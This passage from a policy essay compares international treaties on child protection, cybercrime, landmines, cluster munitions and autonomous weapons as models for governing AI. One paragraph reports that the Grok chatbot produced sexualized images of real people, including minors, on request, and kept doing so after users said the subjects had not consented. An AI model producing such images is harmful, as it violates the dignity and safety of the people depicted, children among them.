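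This is only one country, and an unusual one, because nearly every other state had joined the convention before the protocols existed and so could not have moved from the narrow treaties to the broad one. The case is better evidence of whether a narrow treaty can avoid an objection to a broad one than of whether it can weaken that objection.

#### How much the protocols asked

The child soldiers protocol did require some change. The convention had set 15 as the minimum age for taking a direct part in fighting, and the protocol raised it to 18. The United States recruits 17-year-olds and had resisted a strict rule, so the negotiators settled on a duty to take "all feasible measures" to keep soldiers under 18 out of direct combat. States may still accept volunteers at 16 or 17. The United States had to change much less to comply with the protocol on sexual exploitation, because its laws already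 met almost all the requirements.

Both treaties took almost eight years to go from first talks to binding law, even though hardly any government would publicly defend the practices they addressed. Working groups began on both in 1994 and finished in early 2000, and the protocols took effect in 2002.

A treaty on a popular subject can also attract few members. UNICEF's *Strengthening the Convention on the Rights of the Child* explains that such protocols are optional because their duties may be more demanding than those of the original treaty. A third protocol, from 2011, lets children bring complaints against their own governments to the UN committee. Only about 50 states have joined it, less than a third as many as joined either of the first two. Governments were much more willing to promise to punish offenders than to let children file complaints when governments broke that promise.

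### Does existing law cover images made with AI?

The sexual exploitation protocol requires its parties to criminalize producing, distributing, importing, exporting, offering or selling child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which the text calls child pornography. They must also criminalize possessing it for any of those purposes, but they don't have to criminalize possession for private use. Other articles cover extradition, sharing evidence, seizing the proceeds and protecting child victims in court. Parties must also make companies liable, but each state decides whether that liability is criminal, civil or administrative, and its own legal principles can limit the duty.

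The definition predates generative AI but is broad, covering any representation, "by whatever means", of a child in real or simulated explicit sexual activity. A photograph of a real girl altered with AI to show her naked in a sexual pose clearly falls within it. It is less clear whether a realistic image of a child who does not exist counts as a representation of "a child". In 2019 the UN committee encouraged states to outlaw such images, especially when offenders use them to exploit children, but its guidelines are not binding.

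American law sets different limits. In April 2002, two months before the Senate approved the protocol, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that only appear to show minors, reasoning that nobody had abused a child to make them. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law against obscene images. A separate ban on altered pictures of identifiable children stayed in force.

Later treaties mention artificial images more directly, but they also let governments opt out.

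| Treaty | Images of children who do not exist | How a state can narrow the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Optional protocol on sexual exploitation (2000) | Arguably covered | By interpretation or a reservation |
| Budapest Convention on cybercrime (2001) | Covered if realistic | It may decline to apply this part |
| Lanzarote Convention on sexual abuse of children (2007) | Covered | It may exempt making and possessing them |
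| UN Convention against Cybercrime (2024) | Covered | It may limit the crime to material showing existing people |

In a joint statement, the committees for the Council of Europe's Budapest and Lanzarote conventions took the view that both treaties already cover AI-generated child sexual abuse material (Council of Europe, *Creating, altering and distributing AI-generated child sexual abuse material is criminalised*). They also encouraged governments to review any reservations (statements by which a state excludes part of a treaty for itself) that might hinder prosecutions. Under one such reservation, the United States applies the Budapest rule on realistic images only as far as its constitution allows.

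These differences matter in cross-border cases because a government can often refuse to help with an investigation if the conduct is not a crime under its own law. Suppose police in one country find abuse images on a server in another, where the law covers only images of real children. The second country's authorities might ask for evidence that the child is real before they release the account records. But the police may need those records to find out who made the images and whether a real child was involved.

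Two Catholic-aligned advocacy groups objected to the opt-outs while governments were finishing the UN cybercrime treaty. FAFCE (2024), a federation of family associations in Europe, warned that the draft had "a huge hole" for AI-made images and was less clear than the optional protocol. C-Fam's *The New UN Cybercrime Treaty Opens the Door to Child Pornography* also criticizes an exception for teenagers who share sexual images of themselves. Supporters wanted the exception so that prosecutors would not treat these teenagers as offenders. Both sides wanted to protect children but disagreed about how to define the crime.

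### How the Budapest Convention grew

The Budapest Convention opened for signature in November 2001 and took effect in July 2004, after five ratifications. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of June 2, 2026. Another 13 states had been invited to join. Fourteen of the parties had joined since December 2023, including Benin, Ecuador, Fiji and New Zealand, so negotiations on a rival UN treaty did not stop the convention from growing.

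Child protection was only part of the convention's appeal. It also covers hacking and computer fraud, and gives police in different countries a common way to obtain electronic evidence of any crime, so a government might join for the evidence alone. Still, the drafting history gives some idea of which subjects were easier to agree on. The main text covers CSAM, but racist and xenophobic material was left to an optional protocol in 2003, largely because the United States could not accept the proposed rules under its constitutional protection of speech. By June 2026 that protocol had 38 parties, fewer than half the convention's total.

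A second protocol opened for signature in 2022 to speed up access to electronic evidence, partly by letting investigators ask a foreign company directly for a subscriber's details. Many governments have signed it, but parliaments have been slow to ratify it. In June, 48 signatories, including the United States, had not ratified it. Only four countries (Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia) were parties, one short of the number needed for it to take effect.

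Negotiators of the UN treaty that followed the Budapest Convention reused much of the convention's language on hacking offenses and on preserving and seizing data, so part of the later agreement can be traced to the earlier one, as the stepping-stone claim requires. But the UN treaty mainly extends similar rules to more countries. Russia had refused to join the Budapest Convention, objecting in particular to a clause that lets investigators reach data in another country with the consent of the person entitled to disclose it, and it proposed the UN treaty as an alternative. Dissatisfaction with the Budapest Convention therefore helped produce the UN treaty, as did the reused language, which Russia's opponents were happy to keep.

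### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The UN General Assembly set up negotiations on the cybercrime convention in December 2019 and adopted the text without a vote on December 24, 2024. Article 14 covers child sexual abuse material, Article 15 covers grooming, meaning contact with a child to prepare for a sexual offense, and Article 16 covers intimate images shared without consent. Russia had wanted a much wider treaty. Judging by the headline of Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*, Russia asked for the treaty to include crimes such as "discrediting the authorities" but got one on hacking and fraud.

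The UN Convention against Cybercrime opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 with 72 signatories. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* records a late cluster of signatures in September 2026, including those of India, Indonesia, Norway and the Netherlands. There were 96 signatories by December 4, but only three states had ratified, according to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. The United States had not signed.

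The cybercrime convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. It has received three in 13 months and needs 37 more. That is slow, but it does not mean the treaty has failed. The UN's convention on organized crime also needed 40 ratifications and took about two and a half years to get them. Russia plans to send the cybercrime convention to its parliament by the end of 2026 and to ratify it with reservations.

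Qatar, one of the three states that have ratified the UN cybercrime convention, rejected its articles on children. In February it told the UN that it did not consider itself bound by Articles 14, 15 and 16, which it said contradict Islamic law and the country's social and cultural values. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit* includes the declaration. Azerbaijan and Vietnam, which ratified in April, accepted all three articles.

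Qatar almost certainly opposes child abuse images, and it joined the optional protocol on sexual exploitation in 2001. It did not explain which wording it disliked, but the exceptions for consensual sexual images are a likely candidate. A government that punishes all sex outside marriage may not want to endorse a text that treats some of these images as harmless. Whatever Qatar's reason, countries that agreed child abuse images are terrible still did not agree on how to define them.

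#### Stuck on who may attend

Governments met in Vienna in January 2026 to write rules of procedure for the treaty's conference of parties, but failed to do so. Tennant, of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, reports that the main dispute was over observers from charities, companies and universities. The EU, Japan and some Latin American countries wanted them admitted fairly freely. Russia and the African Group wanted strict vetting and limits on what observers could discuss, especially on criticism of governments. On the last day, the African Group rejected the chair's final compromise.

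The UN's budget also could not pay for a full week of interpreters, and Vietnam covered the difference. The committee's Brazilian chair, Eduardo Paes Saboia, told the delegates that cybercriminals were "very happy with the result." The next formal session begins on January 18, 2027.

There was a practical case for admitting companies and charities to the meeting, since companies hold most of the evidence in online abuse cases and charities run many of the hotlines that receive reports. But governments that dislike outside scrutiny had the same reasons to resist it here as in any other UN forum, even if they cared about protecting children.

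#### Police powers that reach beyond the listed crimes

Human rights groups have a more basic objection. According to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*, the treaty's duty to cooperate extends beyond hacking and abuse images to any serious crime, meaning any offense with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. A government that imposes five years for insulting the president could therefore ask another country for a blogger's emails. The treaty also requires parties to give their own police powers to search and seize data and, for some offenses, to intercept communications. Critics fear that prosecutors will use these powers against journalists, security researchers and dissidents.

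Article 6 of the treaty rules out any reading that would permit the suppression of human rights, and a state may refuse to help if it has substantial grounds to believe a request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions. These protections work best when the country holding the data is willing to refuse, but two governments that both jail dissidents would have no reason to refuse each other.

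The Budapest Convention also covers evidence of any crime, according to the Council of Europe, but it has attracted less opposition, partly because fewer countries can join. Countries outside the Council of Europe need an invitation, which existing members can withhold, while the UN treaty is open to every state. Wide membership makes child protection attractive as a first subject, but it also makes shared police powers riskier because a larger number of repressive governments can use them. Narrowing the list of crimes helps only if drafters narrow the powers to match.

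### What governments have done about AI and children

The harm is already widespread. A study of 11 countries by UNICEF, the charity network ECPAT and Interpol found that at least 1.2 million children said someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries this was one child in 25, according to UNICEF. Offenders no longer need much skill or equipment. UNICEF USA's *UNICEF Urges Action to Protect Children from AI-Generated Sexual Content* says they can now run open-source image generators on ordinary consumer hardware.

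The main UN texts are recommendations. One is the ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child*, dated November 2025, whose signatories include UNICEF, UNESCO, the UN human rights office and the Committee on the Rights of the Child. UN News reported on it in January 2026 as an urgent call from across the UN system (Lennon, 2026, *From deepfakes to grooming*). The signatories acknowledge that the convention and its protocols "do not directly address AI", but they ask for further guidance rather than a new treaty. They also urge states to criminalize CSAM made or modified with AI.

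Secretary-General Guterres called for the AI Child Safety Pledge in his opening remarks to the UN's AI dialogue on July 6. Governments and companies could act on this nonbinding pledge without waiting for ratification. A Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence followed the next day, with France, Spain and UNICEF leading it. UN News' *New coalition puts children's rights at the centre of the AI age* lists 17 countries:

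- Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Estonia, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Spain
- Brazil, Canada and El Salvador
- Indonesia, Japan and South Korea
- Kenya and Morocco

The United States, China, India, Russia and the United Kingdom are not on the list. UNICEF's *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) also puts the number of countries at 17, but names Sweden among them and adds the EU as a supporter. The members agreed to share evidence, develop practical guidance and take the work to the next UN dialogue in 2027. None of this would require governments to change their laws, yet fewer than a tenth of UN members had joined at the launch.

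Little can be inferred from any one country's absence. Britain is absent despite having some of the world's strictest online safety rules, and a government may not have joined because the coalition is only two days old or because its officials haven't read the declaration. But people who favor starting with children usually expect nearly every country to join, including the major powers, and the coalition's membership doesn't yet support that expectation.

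#### National laws moved faster

Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, found that it would undress people in photographs on request, including minors. Governments acted without waiting for an international agreement. In January, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and California's attorney general opened investigations, as did the European Commission under the EU's Digital Services Act. xAI restricted the feature, but a Reuters investigation found that Grok kept producing sexualized images after users told it the subjects had not consented, according to KSL's *UNICEF calls for criminalization of AI content depicting child sex abuse*. KSL also reported that Britain planned to become the first country to outlaw using AI tools to create child sexual abuse material.

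The EU now bans a type of tool for making abusive images as well as the images themselves. Since December 2, 2026, its AI Act has prohibited "nudification" apps, which make clothed people in photographs appear naked. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim's request.

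Large markets do not need a treaty to act. They acted within weeks of a scandal and changed their laws within a year or two, while the optional protocols took eight years. National rules can also reach a foreign company if it wants to keep doing business in the country. A treaty could help with cases where national rules do much less, such as a person who runs a downloaded model at home or a small website in a country whose police never answer foreign requests.

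### No one has formally proposed an AI protocol on children

No government appears to have formally proposed a protocol specifically on AI and children. The closest to an official call came from a UN special rapporteur, who asked in a statement carried by UNB for "a core multilateral instrument" devoted only to ending the sexual abuse and exploitation of children online. Such an instrument would cover much more than AI, and a special rapporteur is an independent expert who cannot start a treaty negotiation.

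Campaigners have mostly asked for national laws rather than a new treaty. In the 5Rights Foundation's joint statement, *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*, dozens of organizations argued that enough principles already exist and that governments now have to carry them out. They want national laws that require companies to show their systems are safe for children before selling them. These groups would be natural supporters of a child-protection treaty, but they have not asked for one.

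Governments are exploring a new optional protocol to the children's convention on free education. The UN Human Rights Council created a working group for it in July 2024, according to Child Rights Connect's *Lana and Karen Selected to Represent Their Regions* (2025), and the group first met in September 2025. The group has 2025 and 2026 to decide whether a protocol is needed and, if so, to start a draft, according to a timeline in Child Rights Connect's *4th Optional Protocol to the UN Convention* (2026). The Council and the General Assembly would then have to approve the text before states could sign. An AI protocol that began in 2027 would probably go through the same steps.

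#### The cybercrime protocol as a shortcut

The UN cybercrime treaty offers another possible route, because the General Assembly has already asked for a draft protocol on additional crimes. Russia submitted one in June 2026. According to Antipov (2026), in *Нейросети и игровые чаты под прицелом ООН*, a Russian news report, it includes criminal uses of AI and drawing teenagers into crime, next to extremism and the "rehabilitation of Nazism." China's proposal would criminalize the intentional spread of false information with AI. Brazil has raised technology-facilitated violence against women and children, write Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*

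Other governments want to slow down. CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements* reports that the United States argued states should first decide whether they need a protocol at all, since the main treaty is not in force. Brazil itself warned against adding offenses that lack broad agreement. The EU and Norway want any new offenses to be specific to computers, and New Zealand says a new technology does not by itself justify a new treaty duty. Britain proposed asking whether the main treaty falls short and whether other agreements leave a real gap.

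A protocol on AI-made images alone might fail Britain's test, because four treaties already deal with them. A protocol on the tools used to make them would have a better chance. The Budapest Convention and the UN treaty both require parties to outlaw programs designed for hacking, but not programs designed to produce CSAM. Prosecutors might still charge the supplier of such a program as an accomplice, if they could show that the supplier knew what a particular buyer would do with it. A protocol could make it a crime to build, sell or share a model adapted to produce CSAM, as Britain and the EU have begun to do at home.

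The timing is poor, though, because the convention has only three parties, and Antipov notes that the conference of parties cannot consider adopting a protocol until there are 60. Russia's draft also makes it harder to keep the text narrow. Once negotiations open, governments can ask for rules on extremism or false information in exchange for their support on children. Propp describes the January meeting as another opening for Russia's "information control agenda." A separate treaty on children would be easier to protect from such bargaining.

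### Why this harm is easier, and where agreement ends

The sexual abuse of children is easier to negotiate about than frontier AI for several reasons. Almost every country already treats it as a crime, so a treaty can build on existing police units and courts. Abuse images also have no military value, and hardly anyone will defend them in public, which makes it embarrassing for a government to block an agreement. The first two optional protocols to the Convention on the Rights of the Child fit this account, since negotiators had to work around military recruitment policy in the protocol on child soldiers but not in the one on sexual exploitation.

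But the easiest text to agree on would mostly repeat existing law, and the gaps that matter are in subjects on which governments disagree.

Age is the simplest example of how rules on protecting children differ. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child defines a child as anyone under 18, unless national law sets an earlier age of majority. The Budapest Convention lets a party set the limit for child sexual abuse material as low as 16. Companies face the same confusion in their products. In July, UNICEF brought together 27 experts, including people from 14 businesses, and one of them asked whether "child" might mean someone under ten. UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (2026) reports that the participants wanted a global baseline for safety but doubted that it would work across different laws and norms.

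Agreement is harder to reach on speech. Countries agree almost completely about sexual images of real children, agree less about invented ones, and disagree about content that may harm children without being sexual. The UN joint statement covers hate speech, misinformation and material that promotes eating disorders, and adds that any restriction must respect freedom of expression. The United States, Russia and Qatar would apply that condition very differently. A treaty that expanded from "sexual abuse" to "harmful content" could lose the support of many democracies and attract governments looking for a reason to censor.

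Measures to protect children also affect adults. To keep children away from a chatbot, a company has to know which users are children, and UNICEF's participants worried about companies collecting biometric data or credit card details to find out. Governments are divided on whether to require messaging services to look for child abuse images in encrypted messages.

The sharpest disagreement is over what companies must do before they release a model. The 5Rights statement calls for independent proof of safety. People at the UNICEF workshop said that testing delays products and can expose a company to legal trouble if it finds something, and some suggested a certificate to reward companies that test anyway. The Council of Europe's AI convention requires parties to take account of children's needs, but governments can still exempt companies, as 5Rights Foundation's *AI Treaty recognises child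 rights, fails on corporate oversight* points out.

A ban on models built for abuse would avoid most of this dispute, because no legitimate company sells them. But offenders can also misuse general-purpose models, as the Grok case showed. A rule for those models would raise the same questions about testing and downloadable models as a frontier AI treaty. A child-protection treaty that answered those questions might give later negotiators a useful start, but its drafters could no longer count on the easy agreement that made children an attractive subject.

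## Can a coalition start without the major powers? Landmines and autonomous weapons

Hardly any government has a use for images of child abuse, but most armies have at some time wanted landmines, and several now want weapons that choose their own targets. Governments that oppose such a weapon can negotiate with the states that value it, usually in a forum where those states have a veto, or write a treaty without them. They have tried both with landmines, and supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons may soon have to choose between the two approaches.

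### Lasers and landmines in the same forum

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. It is a framework with five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives that remain after a war. The parties decide everything by consensus, including meeting agendas.

In autumn 1995, the parties met in Vienna to discuss blinding lasers and stricter rules on mines. They succeeded on lasers, adopting a protocol on October 13 that prohibits the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was already advertising such a laser, and the US Army was developing another. The United States, Russia and China have all joined the protocol. It had 111 parties by May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a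 Japanese news report that cites it as a case of banning a weapon before it was used in war.

Armies gave up little under the ban on blinding lasers. They kept their lasers for measuring distances and marking targets, even though these can blind people by accident. No army depended on blinding lasers, since all had many other ways to stop an enemy soldier, and an army that used them would have put its own soldiers' eyes at risk. The example suggests that governments have the best chance of banning an AI weapon while it is new and its makers have little to lose.

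The delegates could not agree on landmines, which most of their armies already owned, and needed two more sessions to produce revised rules in May 1996. Anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them, had to contain at least eight grams of iron so that metal detectors could find them. If an army scattered mines from aircraft or artillery, at least 90% had to self-destruct within 30 days. Governments could take up to nine years to meet these technical standards, and the rules did not limit how many mines an army could lay.

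Both subjects were narrow, and the same states negotiated them under the same consensus rule within eight months. The main difference was how much the states with a veto valued each weapon.

### A landmine ban in fourteen months

In October 1996, Canada hosted a conference in Ottawa with 50 participating states and 24 observers. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that Foreign Minister Lloyd Axworthy closed it by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished landmine ban. Austria wrote the first draft. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of charities, had a seat at the final talks in Oslo in September 1997, where a two-thirds majority could settle disputes.

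The United States had preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva body that works by consensus, but the conference never agreed to start. The United States went to Oslo with conditions, including an exception for mines in Korea and a long delay before the ban took full effect. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. Russia and China stayed out too. On December 3 and 4, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa, and it took effect in March 1999.

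This is close to the strategy of starting small that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom describe. The landmine treaty allows no reservations, so countries that join later must accept all of it. But the weaker 1996 rules, which the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all accepted, remained in force. This left the major military powers with looser rules than the countries that joined the treaty.

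### Reports instead of inspectors

The parties to the Mine Ban Treaty promise never to use, make, acquire, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. Each has four years to destroy its stocks, apart from a few mines for training, and ten years to clear its minefields. The other parties can extend the clearance deadline.

Unlike the chemical weapons ban, the treaty has no routine inspections. Governments report every year on their stocks and minefields. A majority of the parties can send a fact-finding mission to a country under suspicion, but they never did in the treaty's first 25 years. In July 2025, Thailand accused Cambodia, also a party, of laying new mines that had maimed Thai soldiers on the border. Cambodia denied it and blamed mines from earlier wars. Standing inspectors might have settled the question quickly.

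Researchers working for the landmine campaign do much of the checking and publish an annual report, Landmine Monitor (2025). They compare what governments report with casualty records, news reports and evidence from the field. This works fairly well for mines that have been laid, because they injure people in public and stay in the ground as evidence. It works less well for hidden stockpiles, and it would not work for a secret AI training run.

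Honest reports do not guarantee compliance either. Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its stockpiled mines and openly reported that it still had several million.

### What changed after the treaty

| Measure | Earlier figure | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Countries in the treaty | 122 signatories in 1997 | 162 parties in 2026 |
| Mines destroyed from stockpiles | | More than 55 million, in 94 countries |
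| Countries that make mines | More than 50 before the treaty | About a dozen actual or possible producers |
| States with mined land | 99 in 1999 | 57 in 2024 |
| Recorded casualties | About 9,000 in 1999 and 3,500 in 2013 | 6,929 in 2025 |

The stockpile figures are the best evidence that the treaty worked, because members had to destroy mines that many would otherwise have kept. Legal trade between governments also nearly stopped, although several exporters had halted sales before the treaty existed. Clearance continues but is slow. *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the British demining charity MAG, puts the total cleared in 2025 at 163 square kilometers of land and 115,000 anti-personnel mines. Global Rift reports that 32 parties have cleared all their known minefields, with Croatia finishing in March 2026.

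Casualty figures are harder to interpret because they include people hurt by other leftover explosives and by homemade mines, which armed groups lay whatever their government has signed. Casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013 and have since roughly doubled. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that the 2025 total was the highest since 2020 and that 84% of the casualties were civilians.

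*Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria, together just over half the world total. Neither country has joined the treaty. Many of the Syrian casualties were people returning home after the civil war, so a ban on new mines would have come too late for them.

### Did the treaty change countries that stayed out?

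Global Rift is too generous in claiming that even the major holdouts largely avoided anti-personnel mines for years. Russia laid them in Chechnya, and India and Pakistan mined long stretches of their border during a military standoff that began in December 2001.

In *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower argues more carefully that a treaty can set a standard that states outside it feel answerable to, even though it does not bind them. They may adopt parts of it, or justify their mines on humanitarian grounds where they once would have seen no need to justify them at all. The United States is a useful test because it has announced several changes to its landmine policy.

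| Year | American policy on anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Congress halts exports |
| 1998 | President Clinton aims to join the treaty by 2006 if the military finds alternatives |
| 2004 | President Bush drops that aim but plans to give up mines that do not self-destruct |
| 2014 | President Obama rules out using mines outside the Korean Peninsula |
| 2020 | President Trump lifts Obama's limits |
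| 2022 | President Biden restores them |
| 2024 | Biden sends mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | The second Trump administration moves to lift the limits again |

Obama's 2014 policy supports Bower, since Obama also promised not to produce or acquire mines that the treaty would prohibit. He thus adopted the treaty's definition without joining the treaty. American forces also seem to have used anti-personnel mines only once in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, in Afghanistan.

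But the halt to exports came five years before the treaty, so concern about civilians was already changing American policy. The United States also spent most of those decades on the offensive against weaker opponents, and mines would have slowed its own troops. The treaty probably still influenced American policy, mainly under presidents who already wanted to limit mines. Their successors could reverse the limits without asking Congress or withdrawing from a treaty, and even Biden set aside his own policy when Ukraine needed mines to slow Russian infantry.

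### Cluster munitions and later campaigns

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and some explode only later, when civilians find them. In 2006, the parties to the conventional weapons convention declined to negotiate a ban. According to the United Nations record, Austria's delegate complained at that year's review conference that the parties had already spent five years on anti-vehicle mines without agreeing on a protocol. Norway invited willing governments to negotiate outside the convention, and they completed the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008. More than 100 states have joined, but the United States, Russia and China have not.

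The landmine ban contributed to the later cluster munitions treaty, which MAG describes as inspired by the ban. Many of the same governments and charities worked on both, and they copied the method of leaving a forum that required consensus. But the later treaty was also narrow, and roughly the same countries did not join.

The 2008 ban on cluster munitions may have prevented a weaker agreement with the major powers that stayed out of it. In 2011, the United States, Russia and China supported a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. It would have required the major powers to give up a large number of old weapons. About 50 countries, most of them supporters of the 2008 ban, objected that the protocol would legitimize the weapons it allowed, and the talks failed. The campaigners protected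 a stricter standard, but the states with the largest stockpiles still had no specific limit on them.

The stricter treaty did affect some companies in countries that had not joined it. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them. It blamed falling orders and a political climate that made foreign sales difficult. The United States still had large stocks, and in 2023 it sent some to Ukraine.

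The same network of charities has since campaigned on incendiary weapons, the bombing of towns and the arms trade. It also helped produce the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, with veterans of the landmine campaign among its founders. A coalition can use its experience with one weapon in campaigns against others, but it has to divide its staff among them. Fruet (2026) writes in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* that in the two months before late October 2026, these groups had to follow meetings on autonomous weapons in Geneva, cluster munitions in Laos and a range of weapons in New York.

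### Five members leave the landmine treaty

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland on February 20. All five border Russia, which has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that the five cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and describes their departures as the largest exit from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

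Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines to comply, so membership had a practical effect. Their governments agreed to give up the mines when they thought a Russian invasion was unlikely. Both countries could also leave easily, because the treaty requires only six months' notice from a country at peace.

A country at war cannot leave the landmine treaty until the fighting ends, which keeps a government from withdrawing just when it most wants mines. This rule applied to Ukraine, which announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. Landmine Monitor calls this unlawful, and Canada and the UN also reject it, according to Global Rift. Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) urged governments to condemn both the suspension and other countries' withdrawals. No one has a practical way to make Ukraine comply while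 it is fighting an invader that uses the same weapon.

Most members have stayed, including Norway, which also borders Russia. The treaty had 166 parties before the departures and now has 162, including new member Lebanon. But Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) warns that new use, production and acquisition of mines are undermining the ban. The withdrawals also show that a coalition can lose members if they are afraid enough of a major power that hasn't joined.

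### The November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons

Parties to the conventional weapons convention began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair later told delegates preparing for the review conference that the group had adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026.

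The report covers weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator intervening. It excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. Armies should keep the weapons it covers under responsible human command and limit their targets, duration and area of operation. Where feasible, people should be able to stop them.

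These details are useful, but they mostly apply existing law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, told governments that the experts had failed to agree on actual prohibitions. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behavior nobody can predict.

#### Three proposals and a compromise

On October 29, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the convention's parties to negotiate. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted no, and China abstained. The vote could not force the parties to do anything. 日本時事新聞 sets out what they had to choose from when the review conference opened in Geneva on November 16:

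| Proposal | What negotiators would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A nonbinding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Conference proposal | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 10 a year |

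American diplomats argued that governments could update a nonbinding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. They also argued that careful use of autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The argument about updates has some merit, but a binding protocol could leave technical details to an annex that the parties revise more often than the main text.

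#### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The proposal for a protocol by 2028 had a clear majority but not consensus.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened. By Thursday evening, all the important parts were in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon, delegates saw a new proposal for a "framework protocol", although few seemed to know what that would mean under a convention that is already a framework. Supporters of a treaty then gave up "framework", and later "protocol",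 in favor of an instrument with binding and nonbinding elements.

At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft mandate was still to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by 3:30. The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Experts will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028, when they are supposed to recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. They must adopt that recommendation by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block it.

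*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the mandate a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The Swiss view is defensible, because experts previously only had to list elements and now have to write a whole document. Thöni told AFP that the process should establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones governments can regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). But after 12 years of talks, governments have still not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

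While the delegates were meeting, Trump and Xi reached their understanding in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions. The US government was willing to endorse a broad principle with its main rival but refused to let 127 other parties turn anything similar into law. Autonomous weapons are valuable to armies now, as drones in Ukraine have shown, and a state that expects to lead in the technology has more to lose from a ban than it did from the ban on blinding lasers.

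### Would a treaty outside the forum help?

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty on AI weapons will have to negotiate it outside the convention. They could hold their own conference, as Canada and Norway did, or ask the General Assembly to start negotiations, where a majority could adopt a text. The 163 states that voted for the October resolution would not necessarily join such a treaty. The resolution called for talks within the convention, with the major powers present, and some governments supported it because it required nothing of them.

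A treaty of willing states could still set a clear rule for their own armies and arms exporters. For instance, it could forbid weapons that target people automatically, a ban the convention's experts could not agree on. Manufacturers that wanted to sell to members would have some reason to design weapons for a human operator. Officers from countries outside the treaty would also have to explain their countries' policies when they fought alongside members, much as the United States has had to explain its landmine policy in NATO.

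日本時事新聞 objects that if the United States, Russia, China and North Korea stay out, a protocol would bind Japan and other members but leave the weapons of Japan's neighbors unregulated. The Baltic states would probably agree, having just left the treaty on landmines, a much simpler weapon. Members would also find it hard to check one another, because changing a drone's software may be enough to let it attack without an operator, while a landmine is either in the ground or not.

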